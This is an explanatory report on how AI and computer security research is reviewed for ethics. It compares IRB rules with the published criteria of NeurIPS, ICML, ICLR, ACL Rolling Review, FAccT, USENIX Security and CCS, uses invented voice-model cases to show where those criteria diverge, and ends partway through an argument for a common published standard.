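# Published standards and procedural transparency in the ethics review of AI research

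## How AI research is reviewed for ethics and what a recognised standard is

Ethics review assesses whether a piece of research, or its publication, raises ethical problems and how to deal with them. Several kinds of body review artificial intelligence (AI) research. Universities and hospitals review studies on people before the studies begin. Some funders and companies examine projects for wider harms. Microsoft Research has done so since 2013, according to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), which describes a similar scheme at Stanford University. Conferences and journals, together called venues, review finished work when deciding whether to publish it. The leading venues in machine learning are conferences, and the biggest have grown very large. Submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according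 to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

No document on how to conduct an ethics review is widely adopted in AI research. Each reviewing body decides for itself what its reviewers check, how they reach a conclusion and how much they disclose.

### What institutional review boards cover

The oldest of these arrangements is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Many countries call it a research ethics committee. According to Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, more than 80 countries have a similar process. American boards work under the Common Rule, a 1991 federal regulation. It was based on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee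 syphilis experiment (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026).

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the current rules on a review board's membership and powers. A board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A study that carries more than minimal risk needs the votes of a majority of the members at a meeting. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond.

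Much AI research never comes before such a board, partly because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own experiments may therefore fall outside it. The legal definition of a human subject excludes more research, because it covers only living individuals about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Bernstein and colleagues report that at Stanford, a project about an algorithm rather than human behaviour does not count as human subjects research, and they conclude that most AI research is outside the boards' remit for this reason.

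Research on data about people often goes without review too. The rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available, and it does not cover information without identifiers. A team that trains a model on public photographs can therefore often proceed without a board weighing the risks. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service lists as an open question whether the rule protects people well enough when developers use their identifiable private information to build AI. It also notes that commentators worry AI makes it easier to identify people in data that the law treats as anonymous.

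Even if Congress or the agencies widened the definition of a subject, a large gap would remain in the kinds of harm a board may consider. Boards weigh risks to subjects against the expected benefits, and under the text that HHS publishes they should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that works equally well for every group, which an authoritarian state then uses to track down dissidents. The study harms no participant, so even if a board saw the proposal, it would have no grounds under the rule to object to that use. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) also distinguishes direct effects on subjects, which boards examine, from downstream applications, with which they are less concerned. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds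 that a board has no authority over what others do with the findings once they are published.

SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, takes a broader view of the boards' task in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. It recommends that boards also identify and try to reduce risks to living individuals who are not legally research subjects, and observes that many boards already do. This would help a bystander in a trial of a delivery robot but would do little for the dissidents, because the recommendation concerns people whom the research itself exposes to risk.

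Developers pay crowdworkers to do small online tasks, such as labelling images or rating a model's answers. These workers clearly take part in AI research, but it is uncertain whether they are human subjects or suppliers of labour. Hawkins and Mittelstadt find the law unclear and publication venues inconsistent. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gives annotators as an example of human subjects, while McKee (2023) points out in *Human Participants in AI Research* that the Association for Computational Linguistics treats annotators and human subjects as distinct.

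McKee used a language model to annotate every paper from recent years of NeurIPS and of AAAI, another large AI conference. About 9% of the papers had collected original data from people, and roughly a quarter of those reported independent ethical review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI). Hawkins and Mittelstadt manually checked a narrower group, the 143 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that used crowdworkers, and found that 15 disclosed IRB review. The two NeurIPS figures probably differ so much because the studies covered different years, used different methods and counted different kinds of paper. Both studies counted only reviews disclosed in the papers. Some research may have been approved without the paper mentioning it, so the low numbers are better evidence of poor reporting than of missing review.

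A board that reviews a computing project may still miss ethical problems. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) cites past security studies whose problems were noticed only at peer review, after the IRB had raised no concern, and suggests that boards may not understand the data sources, methods or risks involved. Much of the ethics review therefore falls to publication venues by default.

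### One paper at NeurIPS 2026

Suppose a team builds a model that infers a speaker's mood from their voice and trains it on recordings from public video sites without asking the speakers. The team submits its paper to NeurIPS anonymously, with a checklist on topics such as reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact.

The paper first goes through technical review. Several reviewers read it under an area chair, who leads their discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs, and the program chairs run the whole process and make the final decisions. In 2026 the reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to complete their reviews.

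The review form in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track includes a question on ethics. A reviewer can answer that there is no concern or only a very minor one, that there is a clear major concern, or that there is a major concern in one or more of eight areas, among them safety and security, environmental impact, and data privacy, copyright and consent. Only the third answer sends the paper to a specialist. A reviewer who is already sure of the problem takes it to the area chair; the handbook's example is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal. Under separate guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers should ask for an ethics review if the work appears to raise an issue under the conference's code of ethics and they do not feel able to judge how serious it is or to suggest a remedy.

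If a reviewer of the voice paper cannot tell whether collecting public recordings in this way respects privacy, they can tick the box for data privacy, which is an ethics flag. A flag reflects the reviewer's doubt as much as the seriousness of the problem, so two equally troubling papers can be handled differently if only one of their reviewers knows the field's privacy practices. NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag a paper not to lower its score before the ethics review, because the flag already marks a concern that would justify rejection if it proved true. Area chairs can also flag papers.

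The flagged paper now goes to ethics reviewers, who volunteer in response to a public call from the conference and assess flagged papers only for ethical concerns. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) asked each of them to review up to five papers, either in the main period from 6 to 20 July or in an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), an ethics reviewer confirms or rejects the concern behind the flag, looks for others, judges whether the authors have done enough about the risk and, where it helps, proposes further measures. The authors need not remove the risk completely, and the organisers expect some flags to be groundless. For the voice paper, an ethics reviewer might find the concern about consent justified and recommend that the team keep the recordings private.

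Authors see these comments without the reviewers' names and can answer them. In 2026 the ordinary reviews came out on 22 July, authors had until 27 July to reply, and their discussion with the reviewers and area chair closed on 3 August. An emergency ethics review could arrive up to ten days after the discussion closed, though NeurIPS promises authors a chance to respond to reviews that the program chairs request late.

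The reviewers and area chairs conferred among themselves until 10 August, the area chairs had another week to write their recommendations, and decisions were due to be announced on 24 September. NeurIPS describes the main committee of reviewers, area chairs and program chairs as the sole decision-maker. Ethics reviewers advise the committee but cannot reject a paper or require its authors to adopt a remedy, and they normally see only papers that someone has flagged. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, but only in extreme cases. In past cases, according to the same call, they gave the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

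Other venues divide the work differently. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, the program chairs study a flagged paper themselves and may then bring in more reviewers.

Conference ethics review is a weaker control than an IRB. An IRB can stop a study before it affects anyone, while an ethics reviewer advises on a study that is already complete, after the data has been collected and the model trained. NeurIPS also lets authors post preprints, so the paper may be online before any reviewer reads it, and a rejection would not take it down.

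### What a reviewing body can publish

Procedural transparency is openness about how review works, and a reviewing body can be open about some parts of it but not others. It can publish its criteria, meaning the questions a reviewer must answer and the threshold at which an answer counts as a problem. It can publish its procedure, that is, who reads the paper, in what order, and who decides. It can also publish its reasons for a decision in a particular case, and its aggregate results, such as how many papers reviewers flagged in a year and what happened to them.

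NeurIPS is most open about procedure, as the detail above suggests. It is less consistent about criteria. It gives reviewers a workable test for when to flag a paper, but explains the grounds for rejection with little more than the phrases "extreme cases" and "grossly violated". The reasons in individual cases mostly stay private. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but publishes an accepted paper's ethics review only if its authors choose to release it. To limit authors' exposure, it also does not publicly label flagged papers. NeurIPS mentions the choice to release an ethics review only for accepted papers, so outsiders will seldom see the reasoning in the rare cases where ethics decided the outcome.

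Aggregate results are easier to release, but they are harder to interpret than they look. In a report on its 2023 ethics review, NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers, or 3.77% of submissions, compared with 474, or 4.37%, the year before. The chairs were encouraged that flags had fallen among dataset papers even though such submissions had more than doubled. From the count alone, it is impossible to tell whether authors had become more careful, or whether reviewers had become less attentive or more confident of handling problems without help.

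### What makes a standard recognised

In this report, a recognised standard is a published, stable document on ethics review that several independent bodies have adopted and that others can use to check their own practice.

A standard is "published" if authors and outsiders can read it before a review begins. "Stable" means that its text is fixed and its versions are dated, so that a paper submitted in May faces the same rules in September. Adoption requires several bodies to commit to the standard; a link on a conference's website is not enough. To be checkable, the standard must be specific enough for an outsider to compare it with what reviewers did and point out any departures.

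The Common Rule is a real standard and does fairly well on all four criteria, though it was written to protect human subjects rather than to govern AI research. It is public and hardly changed between 1991 and 2017. Besides HHS, 15 federal departments and agencies adopted it, but they all belong to one government, so their independence is limited. It also imposes duties that an inspector can verify, such as giving written reasons for a refusal.

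The NeurIPS documents are also public, but one conference wrote them for its own use, and ICLR has its own code. They are not entirely stable either, since the code of ethics in the 2026 handbook lists penalties, including withdrawal of a paper's published status, that are missing from the code on a separate NeurIPS page.

A code of ethics tells researchers how to act but, unlike a review standard, does not specify how a reviewer should decide when they have acted otherwise or only partly complied. Under the code, for example, authors who build a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". In the voice paper, the team explains that it had no practical way to contact thousands of speakers. The code does not establish whether that explanation is good enough or, if it is not, whether the team should add a paragraph, delete the recordings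 or lose its place at the conference. Two conscientious reviewers could give opposite answers without breaching the code. A few clauses do work as rules for a decision, such as the refusal to accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but most do not.

Ethics reviewers have no vote, but their advice influences what authors change and occasionally what a conference publishes. Authors who receive that advice and the public affected by the resulting systems need a way to check how reviewers use their influence.

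## The review criteria that AI and security conferences have published

Machine learning venues have borrowed many of their ethics criteria from NeurIPS, while computer security conferences have drawn on a separate tradition. TMLR, a machine learning journal, adapted its ethics guidelines from those of NeurIPS. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) based its 2024 paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. The criteria still differ because each venue changes what it borrows and NeurIPS has revised its documents several times since 2020.

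### From impact statements to a code at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to include a statement of broader impact discussing the possible good and bad consequences of their work for society. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* that ordinary reviewers would judge only the technical contribution. If someone flagged a paper, a second group with expertise in ethics and machine learning would read it, and NeurIPS would accept it only if that group also approved.

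The next year NeurIPS made the statement optional, narrowed it to negative effects and introduced a checklist. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* lists ethics review, with possible rejection on ethical grounds, among the 2021 changes. Littman's account implies that ethics reviewers could already block a paper in 2020, so the sources differ on when reviewers gained this power.

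NeurIPS (2021) also published ethics guidelines, on the grounds that AI research can harm society once others apply it and that the research itself can cause harm, for example when a team collects data about people without their consent. The Code of Ethics, which NeurIPS adopted in April 2023, keeps the distinction between these two kinds of harm and adds a part on reducing harm. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee behind the code, describe it in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* as the result of a multi-year effort.

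The provisions of the code vary widely in force. In the version that NeurIPS printed for 2026, authors must pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate in their region, must respect the licence of any dataset that has one, and may not circulate research that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. They should not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. For most harms to society, however, authors only have to think about the problem or report it, and can then still submit a paper about a harmful system. They "should consider" whether their technology could discriminate against people or damage the environment, and should report whether someone could use it to impersonate public figures.

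NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) gave more help with hard cases. Most papers present general methods, while harm usually arises in an application, so the guidelines distinguish papers by how closely the method is connected to the application. If a harmful application is incidental, the authors should replace it and still mention the possible misuse. The guidelines give the deliberately extreme example of an ethnicity classifier that could just as well classify birds. If the contribution cannot be separated from a questionable application, as with a system that reconstructs a face from a recording of speech, reviewers should examine whether the scientific merits outweigh the potential harms, but the guidelines do not explain how to compare the two.

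The older page also assigned the final decision to area chairs, whereas the 2026 handbook allows only program chairs to reject a paper on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS condensed the subject matter of ethics review into eight risk areas in its 2024 guidelines for reviewers. Three mainly concern how a team does its research: how it treats the people it studies, whether it had the right to use its data, and whether those data are sound and represent the intended population. The other five mainly concern harm the work could cause through accidents or security failures, unfair treatment of particular groups, deception or harassment, environmental damage, or human rights violations such as intrusive surveillance. The boxes on the 2026 review form repeat the 2024 list almost word for word. NeurIPS also asks ethics reviewers to consider whether a concern depends on cultural context.

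Ethics also affects the ordinary scores. On the 2026 form, a paper can receive one of the two highest ratings only if it has no unaddressed ethical considerations, and the form lists such considerations as one example of a reason for the lowest rating. An ordinary reviewer who is sure of a problem can therefore lower the paper's score directly, which an ethics reviewer cannot do. The reviewer decides how much to lower it. If a paper doesn't discuss how others could misuse its method, NeurIPS lets the reviewer choose whether to request a revision or recommend rejection, as with any other flaw that the authors might fix.

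### ICML limits the risks and ICLR sorts the cases

ICML adapted the guidelines in its *Research Ethics* from the NeurIPS code, but made them shorter and more lenient about remote harms. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, application or data, and must explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages but does not require them to propose remedies. Risks that arise when someone applies a general-purpose method in an unforeseeable or speculative way may fall outside the reasonable scope of a paper. The NeurIPS code has no equivalent limit, although the 2023 NeurIPS guidelines acknowledged that it is difficult to trace a social harm to one general method.

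ICML sorts concerns into six named categories:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- inappropriate applications, for example those that affect human rights
- responsible research practice, which includes IRB approval and consent
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity, such as plagiarism or collusion between reviewers

Cases in the last category go straight to the program chairs without ethics review. Environmental damage, which has its own box at NeurIPS, has no category here.

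NeurIPS has no separate box for legal compliance, while ICML covers it in unusual detail. Under ICML's rules, authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material should address this in the paper's impact statement. They are also responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies, and ICML lists eight practices that the Act bans, including building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. These bans are the most specific criteria in ICML's document, but a legislature wrote them to regulate AI systems, and they do not affect most research.

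*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 review form, in which all the ethics fields are optional. A reviewer can flag the paper, choose the kinds of expertise an ethics reviewer should have, and explain the concern in a text box. NeurIPS reviewers have to answer the ethics question even if they have no concern. ICML had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions, or one for every 440 papers, so it could have sent them only a small share of the papers.

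Besides its code of ethics, ICLR has published its rules for sorting flagged papers, which most venues keep internal. ICLR (2023) described how the program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and decided which ones to pass to an ethics committee. The chairs handled plagiarism themselves, as well as papers on models that might be biased, such as large language models, if nobody had deployed the system and it posed no immediate harm. Studies on people went to the committee only if they carried obvious risks. The committee also received papers with possibly offensive language and cases that were hard to settle. If authors seemed to have no legitimate right to use their data, the case went to senior organisers and the conference's legal team.

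The committee reviewed at least 20 papers in detail. ICLR conditionally accepted five of these, or possibly others with similar problems, and would publish them only after the authors had addressed the committee's concerns. The rest were either accepted after the authors clarified matters or rejected on technical merit.

To save effort, ICLR gave priority for ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Lower-scoring papers would go through ethics review if they came back into consideration. The rule makes sense as a way to keep a conference from publishing unethical work, because a paper that will be rejected anyway needs no second review, but it makes less sense as a way to advise researchers. A team with a weak paper and a serious privacy problem could be rejected without being told about the problem, and then submit the same work elsewhere.

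### Norms and judgement at ACL Rolling Review and FAccT

ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language technology. It has published the clearest threshold of any AI venue. Under its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue", meaning an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of the field.

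This definition excludes much ordinary research, which helps to keep the workload down. It also makes the field's own practice the standard. If most researchers adopt a careless practice, it becomes a norm, and a paper that follows it no longer counts as carrying a risk outside the norms. The guidelines recognise that norms change, but do not specify who decides what they are at any given time.

Reviewers should also describe each problem in terms of the ACL code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. They should not rely on national laws or practices, because the authors may work in another country. The guidelines include sample reviews, some of them bad. In one bad review, the reviewer criticises authors for paying annotators less than the British minimum wage, instead of asking about a local living wage. In another, the reviewer objects that a paper does not document IRB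 approval, although the term applies mainly to research in the United States. In a third, the reviewer warns that a system will bias medical diagnoses but neither cites a provision of the code nor suggests a remedy. An outsider can use these samples to check whether an actual reviewer followed the instructions.

ACL Rolling Review also gives detailed advice on when not to flag a paper. Reviewers and action editors, who manage a paper's reviews, can both raise a flag but must justify it. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) report that for a huge majority of flagged papers, the justification was blank or something like "None". They ask colleagues not to request a full review merely because a paper lacks an ethics section, uses human annotators or deals with a sensitive subject. A clear copyright or consent problem does not need a full review either,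 because the reviewer has already found it and can raise it with the authors directly. NeurIPS similarly reserves ethics reviewers for uncertain cases.

According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review in the past, with one ethics reviewer per paper. For ACL 2025, the *Ethics Chair Handbook* calls for two reviewers per paper where possible. The recommendations are inconsistent about whether ethics review covers what others might do with a sound study. The advice to ethics chairs limits their remit to ethical issues in the execution of the research, but the advice to ethics reviewers includes harmful applications among the problems to look for.

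FAccT relies much more on the reviewer's judgement. ACM FAccT (2026) bases its criteria on the general code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It also lists specific concerns, including unfair pay for annotators, retracted datasets and warfare, and ends the list with "other topics of concern". Reviewers only have to judge whether a possible problem deserves expert attention, not prove that it exists. In guidance updated in August 2026, ACM FAccT adds that the program chairs will take a broad view of ethical concerns and weigh a submission's ethical soundness just as they weigh its methods. Reviewers with such broad criteria are less likely to miss an unfamiliar problem, but authors cannot use the criteria to predict whether a reviewer will object.

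### Computer security and the Menlo Report

Security researchers faced ethical problems earlier than AI researchers because they often study live systems that other people use. In 2009 network researchers were arguing about the ethics of studying botnets, which are groups of computers that criminals have taken over. A researcher who infiltrates a botnet may handle data from the victims' machines. The debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012 and a companion volume in 2013. The report extends the Belmont principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice to research on information and communication technology, and adds respect for law and the public interest.

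The Menlo Report is the closest thing security research has to a common reference, but it took a decade to reach the conferences. The best evidence on this history comes from *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski, 2026), a study of the four leading security conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

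The team collected 99 calls for papers, the documents in which a conference invites submissions and sets its rules, dating from 1998 to 2025. They also gathered 12 messages from USENIX Security chairs and 37 review forms going back to 2019. Review forms are not public, so the team asked senior researchers to retrieve them from conferences whose committees they had served on. Two researchers independently coded every mention of ethics in the calls and messages and agreed in 96.9% of cases. The team then interviewed ten senior researchers, mostly former chairs, and ten junior researchers, mostly doctoral students. The interviews took place between April 2025 and January 2026 and included a questionnaire in which participants rated possible reforms.

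The documents are strong evidence of what the conferences told authors and when. The set of review forms is less complete, since only two came from IEEE S&P, both from 2025. The interviews show a range of opinion but not how common each view is, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part. The team also told participants to ignore feasibility when rating the reforms, which probably raised the ratings.

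USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention research ethics in its call for papers, with a single sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P was the first to cite the Menlo Report, in 2022, and USENIX Security and NDSS were also citing it by 2025. Hantke and colleagues infer that the debates behind the report had stayed within a small group. Their interviewees found the report hard to act on and too focused on the problems of its time. The US Department of Homeland Security, which published the report, has since archived it.

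The conferences moved faster after a scandal over research on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted flawed code to the kernel's maintainers to test whether the maintainers would notice. The researchers had not asked for consent, and IEEE S&P accepted the resulting paper for its 2021 symposium. Nine of the 20 interviewees connected this case with the changes that followed, though one senior researcher thought it had only sped them up.

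In 2022 IEEE S&P and USENIX Security each set up a standing ethics committee to examine flagged papers and advise the program chairs. USENIX Security's first committee was a semi-formal group of 15 experienced reviewers. By early 2026 NDSS had a committee too, while CCS left ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks. One or two committee members typically read a flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, but only the program chairs can reject it. In a few cases, conferences have published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page.

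USENIX Security now places more of the burden on authors than any of the machine learning venues. It has required an ethics section in every paper since 2025, and for 2026 it requires a separate appendix of up to one page titled "Ethical Considerations". Authors must also attest that they considered the ethics of the work, believe they acted ethically and have ethical plans for after publication. The chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

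The appendix should normally contain a stakeholder analysis, in which authors identify everyone the work could affect, describe the possible harms and explain how they reduced them. According to guidelines quoted in University of Edinburgh slides, authors must also report the harms they did not reduce, and must justify both doing the research and publishing it. They may do so by weighing harms against benefits or by showing that they violated nobody's rights. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX Security described the advice as a starting point and allowed authors to follow other procedures.

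ACM CCS has partly adopted this policy. Its *Call for Papers* refers authors to the USENIX Security 2026 policy for guidance on community standards, but requires the appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, such as those that involve human subjects, user data or the analysis of real vulnerabilities. It also states that approval by an institutional board is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. The link between the two policies lasts only as long as both conferences keep it in their yearly calls.

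### The criteria side by side

The table compares the published criteria at seven venues. The ICLR entry describes the 2023 conference.

| Venue | Areas covered | Threshold | Who may flag | Powers | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Eight, from human subjects to environment | A major concern that would justify rejection if proved | Reviewers and area chairs | Ethics reviewers advise; program chairs can reject in extreme cases | Authors see the ethics review and may publish it if the paper is accepted |
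| ICML 2026 | Six, including legal compliance | Risks directly tied to the work; speculative ones may be out of scope | Reviewers | Ethics reviewers assess flagged papers; program chairs decide integrity cases | Form asks flagging reviewers to explain in detail |
| ICLR 2023 | Bias, human subjects, data rights, offensive language and others | Committee takes immediate harm, deployed systems and hard cases | Technical reviewers | Acceptance can depend on changes | Comments to authors |
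| ACL Rolling Review | Applications, methods, data, people and honesty | Increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms | Reviewers and action editors | Ethics reviewers propose remedies; conferences can attach conditions or reject | Each issue tied to the ACL code, with a remedy |
| ACM FAccT 2026 | Open-ended list | Reviewer thinks experts should look | Reviewers | Program chairs decide | Extra reviews go to authors |
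| USENIX Security 2026 | All stakeholders and harms | Missing or inadequate ethics appendix; otherwise case by case | Reviewers, who assess ethics in every paper | Committee advises; chairs decide | Committee can question authors |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Human subjects, user data, vulnerabilities and similar | Any potential concern requires an appendix | Authors must identify concerns themselves | Track chairs handle cases; missing appendix can mean rejection without review | No rule in the call's ethics section |

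The areas overlap a good deal, but the thresholds have much less in common. NeurIPS asks how serious the concern would be if it were true, ICML how directly the risk is connected to the work, and ACL Rolling Review how the risk compares with normal practice. A risk that is serious and direct but normal for the field would therefore raise concern under the first two tests but not the third.

### A voice-cloning paper under different criteria

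In an invented case, a team builds a model that can imitate any speaker from ten seconds of audio. The team trained the model on speech from public videos without asking the speakers, although the video site's terms of use forbid automated downloading. Its paper includes a paragraph on the danger of fraud. The team plans to put the model online for anyone to download.

NeurIPS makes the most explicit demand for consent. Its code tells authors to ask for consent or explain why they could not, and the 2023 guidelines raise the same question about material from public forums. ICML includes participant consent in the title of a flag category, but its example for that category concerns IRB approval of human subjects research. It is unclear whether ICML would regard people in scraped videos as participants. At ACL Rolling Review, missing consent would probably not lead to an ethics review on its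 own, since Alikhani and Prabhakaran tell reviewers to raise such problems in their ordinary reviews. If most speech researchers also train on public recordings without consent, the omission may not count as a substantial issue.

The venues differ more sharply over the site's terms of use. ICML includes terms of use under legal compliance and, where appropriate, expects evidence that authors followed local law. ACL Rolling Review tells ethics reviewers not to rely on national law. They can still object under the ACL code, which allows researchers to access computing resources only with authorisation or when the public good compels it. One of the sample reviews contains this objection, to a team that scraped a website. But the team had also deceived the website's moderators to reach private data and then released the usernames, so the example does not show how reviewers should treat the scraping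 of public videos.

NeurIPS requires authors to respect the licences of datasets, but a website's terms of use are not a dataset licence. If the downloading was illegal where the team works, NeurIPS might prohibit the paper under its ban on research that builds on illegal activity, even if the paper had seemed to need only an explanation. ICML's list of practices banned in the European Union does not settle the question, because its item on scraping concerns images of faces.

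The venues agree that the team should discuss impersonation. Even ICML's exception for speculative risks would not justify leaving it out, since the model's purpose is to imitate voices. The paragraph on fraud might therefore satisfy all three venues on this point. ICML also says that papers relying on personally identifiable information should make reasonable efforts to prevent anyone from being identifiable in the outputs, but a good voice clone is identifiable by design. Read literally, the provision would rule out almost any successful work on voice cloning, which ICML almost certainly did not intend.

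The three venues would treat the planned release differently. Under the NeurIPS code, a model with a high risk of misuse should be released with safeguards that control its use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, so an unrestricted download would depart from the NeurIPS code. ICML encourages remedies but doesn't require them, so the team could keep its plan if it explained its reasons. ACL Rolling Review has no general rule on releasing models, but in one sample review, about a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation, the reviewer concludes that the most the authors can do is promise to withhold the model, data and code. An ethics reviewer who found voice cloning comparably dangerous could recommend the same.

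If the team submitted to USENIX Security instead, it would need more than a paragraph in the main text. It would have to add an appendix that considered both the recorded speakers and the potential victims of fraud, and it would have to defend publication separately from the research. CCS would also require an appendix, because the project uses people's data. Neither conference states in its call how convincing the defence must be.

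The choice of venue also affects who reads the paper. Under ICLR's 2023 rules, doubts about the right to use the videos would go to senior organisers and lawyers. If nobody had deployed the model and the chairs saw no immediate harm, they might handle the remaining concerns without the ethics committee. If its average score were 4, the paper might not receive an ethics review at all.

No venue explains how much risk of fraud is acceptable in return for a useful speech model. The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines come closest, because they include a similar example, reconstructing a face from speech, and have reviewers compare scientific merit with potential harm. Two reviewers who follow these guidelines might still disagree. One might recommend acceptance because the model could let patients who have lost their voices speak in them again, while the other might recommend rejection because criminals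 could deceive people with a relative's cloned voice.

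## The case for a common published standard

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-chaired ethics review at NeurIPS in 2021, wants conferences to work together to unify their governance of research. She argues that when each conference has its own rules, it is harder to hold anyone accountable for an ethical problem. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), a report by Partnership on AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CIFAR on a workshop for conference organisers, includes her recommendation. Some workshop participants added that reviewers struggle to know which principles to apply to research from many countries. One suggestion was to start from norms that many states already share, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

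A common standard need not be strict. The four NeurIPS 2022 ethics chairs, including Raji, made consistency their main aim for the year, but in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) they opposed rigid protocols and preferred educating authors to penalising them. The case for a common standard consists of five arguments with separate premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

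### Notice

It is unfair to penalise people under a rule they could not have known about when they acted, so a venue should publish its criteria before applying them. Most venues now do this to some extent.

Timing is another reason for a common standard. Authors make decisions such as whether to ask for consent months or years before submitting a paper, often before choosing a venue. A team that records speakers in 2026 cannot look up the rules that NeurIPS or ICML will apply in 2027. The team could know them in advance only if the venues shared a document and seldom changed it.

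Quick rule changes can catch authors off guard, as happened to many when USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory for 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first review cycle, mainly because the section was missing. USENIX's 2025 submission instructions list changes from previous editions, including changes since the first cycle of that same year. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reported that the requirements changed again for 2026, when the stakeholder analysis became compulsory.

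Half of the 20 security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that guidelines change every year, even at the same conference. One junior researcher feared that more papers would be rejected over small mismatches, and disliked having to rewrite ethics sections to suit each conference's framework. Twenty interviews show the range of views but not how common they are. The rejections for a missing section are firmer evidence, but they don't show whether authors knew what conduct the conference would accept.

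Reviewers also need to know the standard in advance. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported a lot of uncertainty about which papers to flag. Some reviewers had flagged papers because the results were poorly presented. The program chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year, but according to Luccioni and colleagues, people were still asking in 2022 whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper.

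### Equal treatment

Venues should judge similar studies the same way, because the ethics of a study do not depend on who reviews it. One of the security researchers had seen one top conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, heard a similar complaint when they interviewed 16 members of a European research group that studies the internet, partly by scanning large numbers of machines. One member said that venues have different ethics standards, with no minimum, and that even strict venues accept papers whose authors overlooked clear ethical problems.

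These individual recollections don't establish how often this happens. The second conference may also have received an improved version of the rejected paper. Even if the paper was unchanged, the two committees might have disagreed while applying the same rules, as NeurIPS ethics reviewers often have.

Deciding which cases are alike is also difficult. Suppose two teams collect voice recordings without consent, one from politicians' speeches and the other from patients' video diaries. A standard that mentions only consent would treat them identically, though most people would see a difference. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) describes the dilemma for medical boards. A mechanical procedure guarantees consistency but excludes many morally relevant factors, while discretion allows for those factors but produces inconsistent decisions. The article compares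 ethics review with criminal sentencing and favors discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency.

A supporter of a common standard can accept much of this, because a standard could include decided cases as well as rules. In *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*, Holly Fernandez Lynch, co-chair of a consortium on research ethics oversight, says that review boards, unlike courts, seldom have a formal way to rely on past decisions. The consortium ran a pilot at the University of Pennsylvania to test whether summaries of board decisions could serve as precedents. Hantke and colleagues similarly suggest that security conferences share anonymised decisions to reject papers. With such a collection, reviewers could compare a new paper with earlier ones without reducing every case to a rule.

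### A criterion to contest

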